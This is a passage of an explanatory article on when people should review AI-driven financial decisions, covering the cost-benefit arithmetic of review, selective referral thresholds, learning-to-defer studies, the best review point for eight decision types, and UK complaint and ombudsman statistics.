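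- Loss to both that a review prevents: 0.03 × $3,150 × 0.70 = $66.15

A $4 review is worth more than 16 times its cost to the lender and applicant combined, but the lender would save 85 cents by skipping it. Fines and compensation make the lender bear some of the applicant's loss, but only if somebody discovers the mistake.

The calculation also treats each decision separately, although many small errors can have one cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that last night's software update makes the company overpay one in ten of its next 20,000 invoices by $20. For a single invoice, the expected loss that a review prevents is:

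0.01 × 0.1 × $20 × 0.70 = 1.4 cents

No individual invoice is worth checking. But if the fault exists, it will cost $40,000, and each random check has a 7% chance of exposing it. Fifty checks would expose it about 97% of the time, for $200:

0.01 × $40,000 × 0.97 = $388

After every update, the company should therefore check a batch of invoices before paying the rest, even though the formula rejects each one.

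Finally, the probabilities may be wrong. The $50,000 payment would still be worth reviewing if its risk of error were 0.012% instead of 0.2%, so a bad estimate is unlikely to change that decision. The decision on the $200 invoice is more sensitive to error, because the invoice would be worth reviewing at a risk of about 2.9%. If the company estimated its 1% from three errors in a sample of 300, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. Some invoices are also much riskier than the average, such as those with a new bank account number, and the company should calculate their risk separately.

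### Sending uncertain cases to people

In selective referral, the system decides cases with high confidence scores and passes the rest to people. This puts reviewers where errors are most common, if low scores are a good predictor of errors.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. Of 1,000 applicants with a predicted default risk of 10%, about 100 should default. A model can be calibrated overall but wrong about a smaller group. Suppose 96 of the 900 salaried applicants default, but only 4 of the 100 agency workers do. The total is 100, as predicted, but the model has overstated the agency workers' risk by a factor of 2.5. A lender has to check calibration for each group separately, and again whenever the model or the applicants change.

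The firm then has to choose a threshold for referral. Rearranging the formula above, a case should go to a person if:

*p* > *c* ÷ (*L* × *d*)

Suppose an insurer's reviews cost $20 each and detect 70% of errors. If a wrong decision would cost $2,000, the insurer should refer any case with a risk of error above 1.4%, which includes cases where the model's confidence is 98%. If a wrong decision would cost $200, the threshold is 14%. An insurer that refers every case below 90% confidence, whatever the amount, therefore reviews too many small claims and too few large ones.

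Credit models need a slightly different approach, because the right decision can be clear even when repayment is uncertain. If a lender refuses applicants whose risk of default is 15% or more, it should clearly refuse one with a 40% risk, even though she would probably repay. The decision is doubtful when the risk is close to 15%. Approving and refusing are then worth about the same to the lender, so a reviewer with no new information adds almost nothing. But one new fact, such as a permanent job that starts next month, can easily change the decision. Borderline applications should therefore go to people who can find such facts.

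Selective referral cannot catch confident errors. The model's range for the nurse's default risk started at 16%, above the 15% limit, so a referral system would have treated her as a clear refusal. A firm therefore also needs to review a random sample of the model's confident decisions and any case that meets a fixed trigger, such as a difference between the income figure the firm received and the one the model used.

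Referral can also overwhelm the reviewers. If unfamiliar applications double the number of referrals in a week, reviewers have half as much time for each one, just when the model is least reliable. The Financial Stability Board suggests that firms define triggers, based on performance measures or user requests, for switching between forms of oversight. For example, a lender could pause automatic refusals for one product if referrals exceed what its staff can handle.

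### Models that learn when to defer

A model that refers its most uncertain cases to people doesn't account for whether they would decide those cases any better. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel trained models to predict some cases and defer others, taking into account the strengths and weaknesses of the decision-maker who would receive them. In tests with simulated rather than human decision-makers, this could make the combined decisions more accurate and fairer, even when the decision-maker was inconsistent or biased.

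Jean Alves and colleagues applied the idea to fraud in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024). Their system divides cases between a model and a team of analysts, each with a limit on how many cases they can take. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with simpler methods. The nine analysts were again simulated, and real ones get tired and change their habits. To train such a system, a bank would also need records of its analysts' past decisions and of which were right, but lenders cannot find out whether they were right to refuse an applicant.

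The information shown to reviewers can also affect how well they judge. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues asked people to judge wildlife photographs that a model had deferred. People did best when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction. Lending officers may react differently, but a bank could easily test this by hiding the model's score on half of its referred files.

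### Where to review eight decisions

A person can review a decision while it is being made, before it takes effect, afterwards, or when somebody appeals. The best time depends mainly on how much harm a delay or a wrong decision would cause.

| Decision | Best point for the main review | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Loan refusal | Before, if the case is borderline or the data conflict; otherwise on appeal | A reviewer or the applicant can supply facts missing from the file |
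| Account closure | Before | The customer may lose access to wages and rent payments, and a planned closure can wait a day |
| Fraud block | After, within minutes | A block is easier to undo than a payment, and the customer can confirm what she bought |
| Suspicious-activity report | Before | The customer does not know about the report, so she cannot appeal |
| Insurance claim denial | Before | The claimant may be ill or living in a damaged home, and more documents may settle the question |
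| Large payment | Before | The money may be impossible to recover |
| Investment advice | During | An adviser can ask about plans and worries that no form covers, and bad advice may take years to show |
| Routine posting | After, from a sample before the books close | Errors are usually small and easy to correct |

Banks file suspicious-activity reports with the authorities when they suspect money laundering. Britain and many other countries prohibit the bank from tipping off the customer, so nobody outside the bank will correct a mistaken report. A person should therefore read each report before the bank sends it. The bank also needs to check a sample of accounts that triggered no alerts.

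Insurers can let an AI system pay small, well-documented claims by itself and send every proposed denial to a claims handler. Most claimants then get their money quickly, and nobody loses a claim without a person reading it. The system will pay some claims wrongly, but the insurer can estimate that cost from a sample. The insurer also has to keep the queue for denials short, because even a careful review does harm if it takes two months. LBC's *Regulators urge insurers to act on problems with communication and delays* reports that the British financial ombudsman upheld 50% of complaints about claim delays over five years, compared with an average of 34% for insurance complaints.

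The head of Saifr, which sells AI for compliance work, told FinTech Global that some firms delegate low-risk decisions to AI but none are ready to delegate high-risk ones. According to the article, firms are likely to move more cautiously in credit and underwriting than in fraud detection, and investment advice remains particularly sensitive. The article quotes suppliers and contains no survey of financial firms.

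### Who appeals, and how often they win

Appeals have an advantage over every other kind of review because the person who appeals often has the missing information, such as their own income.

In Britain, a dissatisfied customer first complains to the firm. According to the FCA (2026), firms closed 1.72 million complaints in the second half of 2025 and upheld 56% of them. These figures exclude a separate return for consumer credit, so they give little information about refused loans. Investment Week's *FCA records rise in complaints with investment product complaints up 25%* (2026) reports 1.85 million complaints in the first half of 2026, up 6.3%.

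A customer who disagrees with the firm's answer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free alternative to the courts that Parliament set up. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* gives these figures for the year to March 2026:

- It received 214,600 complaints, down from 305,700 the year before.
- It upheld 30% of complaints in the customer's favour, down from 34%.
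- Consumers, or friends and family acting for them, brought about 82% of the cases.
- It recorded 25% of consumers as vulnerable, up from 10%, but it had also trained its staff to identify vulnerability better.

Volumes have since stayed at about this level, with 110,500 complaints from April to September 2026, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September* (2026).

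The results vary widely by product. The Financial Ombudsman Service published these figures for January to March 2026. The uphold rates are for cases it resolved in the quarter, many of which arrived earlier:

| Product | New complaints | Uphold rate |
|---|---|---|
| Current accounts | 8,635 | 28% |
| Car or motorcycle insurance | 3,968 | 34% |
| Personal loans | 2,178 | 21% |
| Buildings insurance | 1,726 | 38% |
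| Private medical or dental insurance | 523 | 20% |
| Advised investment portfolios | 81 | 56% |
| All products | 53,015 | 28% |

Financial Planning Today reports that the service resolved 299 complaints about investment advice over the whole year and upheld 44% of them. Few customers complain about advice, but those who do win fairly often.

These figures don't separate AI-driven decisions from human ones, so they can't show which kind is wrong more often. Many of the complaints are not about refusals. Of the 22,800 credit card complaints in 2025/26, 8,800 came from people who thought the lender had given them credit they couldn't afford. According to MoneyAge's *31,300 complaints sent to Ombudsman in 2025*, the ombudsman received 31,300 complaints about fraud and scams in 2025, about 20,000 of them from people who had authorised a payment to a fraudster. Those customers wished the bank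 had stopped the payment.

Today in the Markets' *‘Debanking’ complaints to UK financial ombudsman surge* reports almost 3,900 complaints about account closures in one financial year, up from about 2,700 the year before. The ombudsman ruled for the customer in 36% of cases, which supports having a person review a closure before the customer loses the account.

### The people who never complain

An uphold rate is not an error rate. Suppose that a lender refuses 10,000 applicants, 300 of them wrongly. If 5% of the wrongly refused appeal and 1% of the others do, the lender receives 15 justified appeals and 97 unjustified ones:

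15 ÷ (15 + 97) = 13%

The uphold rate of 13% is more than four times the true error rate of 3%, yet the appeals correct only 15 of the 300 errors. Uphold rates also change with the mix of cases. From April to June 2026, the Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 26% of all complaints and 30% of those that were not about commission on car loans.

In the FCA's Financial Lives survey, most product holders who had a problem in the year to May 2024 did not complain about it. The share who did was 33% for insurance, 24% for credit agreements or day-to-day accounts, and 13% for mortgages. If people complain about wrong decisions as often as about other problems, a lender that corrected every justified complaint would still leave about three quarters of its errors in place.

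The most common reason for not complaining was that people thought nothing would happen. For credit agreements, 46% of those who didn't complain gave this reason, 16% thought complaining was too difficult and 13% didn't know how. Those who expected difficulty may have been right, since in 57% of cases people who complained or tried to complain found it difficult or impossible.

Refused applicants are probably even less likely to appeal. The survey's complaint figures cover people who hold a product, so they leave out those the lender turned down. It also found that 8% of adults, or 4.6 million people, were refused a financial product or service in the previous two years. Another 8.3 million, or 15%, avoided applying for one because they expected a refusal or thought they could not afford it, so they had no decision to appeal.

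Time limits exclude others. Mondaq's *Turning Back Time* explains that a customer generally has to go to the ombudsman within six years of the event or, if later, within three years of when she should have realised she had reason to complain. In 2026, the High Court ruled that the ombudsman could not use the bank's failure to correct older lending decisions as a reason to reopen them. An applicant who never learns that the lender used the wrong income figure has little chance of complaining in time.

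Firms can make appeals more useful. The Financial Stability Board suggests telling customers when AI might materially influence a decision about them, and giving them a way to request a review. Showing the applicant the main figures used would help more, because she could then spot a wrong one. The lender should also look for similar cases after each successful appeal. If the nurse won her appeal, the lender could search for other applicants whose two income figures differed, which would help the agency workers who never complained.

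### Every refusal, or only some?

Since so few people appeal, a lender could have a person review every adverse decision, meaning one that goes against the customer. There is a good case for this, because the customer bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal and the lender gets no later evidence of its mistake. Adverse decisions are also usually a minority, so reviewing them takes less work than reviewing every decision. And a blanket rule doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own errors, which may be wrong for the people who most need help.

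The case against it starts with time. Suppose that a lender refuses 4,000 applications a month and has 200 hours for review. It can choose between:

- all 4,000 refusals at three minutes each;
- 700 refusals that are borderline or contain conflicting data, plus 100 chosen at random from the rest, at 15 minutes each.

An officer can read the score and the main figures in three minutes, which is roughly what the officer in the nurse's case did. Fifteen minutes gives an officer time to compare the payslips with the model's inputs and phone the applicant.

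Reviewing only refusals also pushes decisions toward more lending, because the officer can turn a refusal into an approval but never the reverse. Any decision he wrongly changes becomes a wrong approval, which can hurt the customer too, as the thousands of complaints about unaffordable credit show. A lender that reviews borderline refusals should therefore also review some borderline approvals.

For loan refusals, targeted review is the better choice, as long as the lender also reviews a random sample of files and makes appeals easy. Without the random sample, nobody would find the errors that the model made with high confidence. A person should review every account closure, denial of a substantial insurance claim and suspicious-activity report, because there are fewer of these, the harm is greater or an appeal comes too late, and the reviewer can usually find out more.

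The random files also tell the lender when to change its mind. Suppose that a 15-minute review costs £10, that it detects 70% of wrong refusals, and that each one costs the lender and the applicant £500 between them. Reviewing all the remaining refusals is worthwhile if more than about 2.9% of them are wrong:

10 ÷ (500 × 0.70) = 2.9%

If reviewers find no errors in 300 files checked at random over three months, the true error rate is probably below 1.4%, even allowing for errors they miss, and the lender can keep its current process. If they find 15, the lender should have a person review every refusal until it has found the cause.
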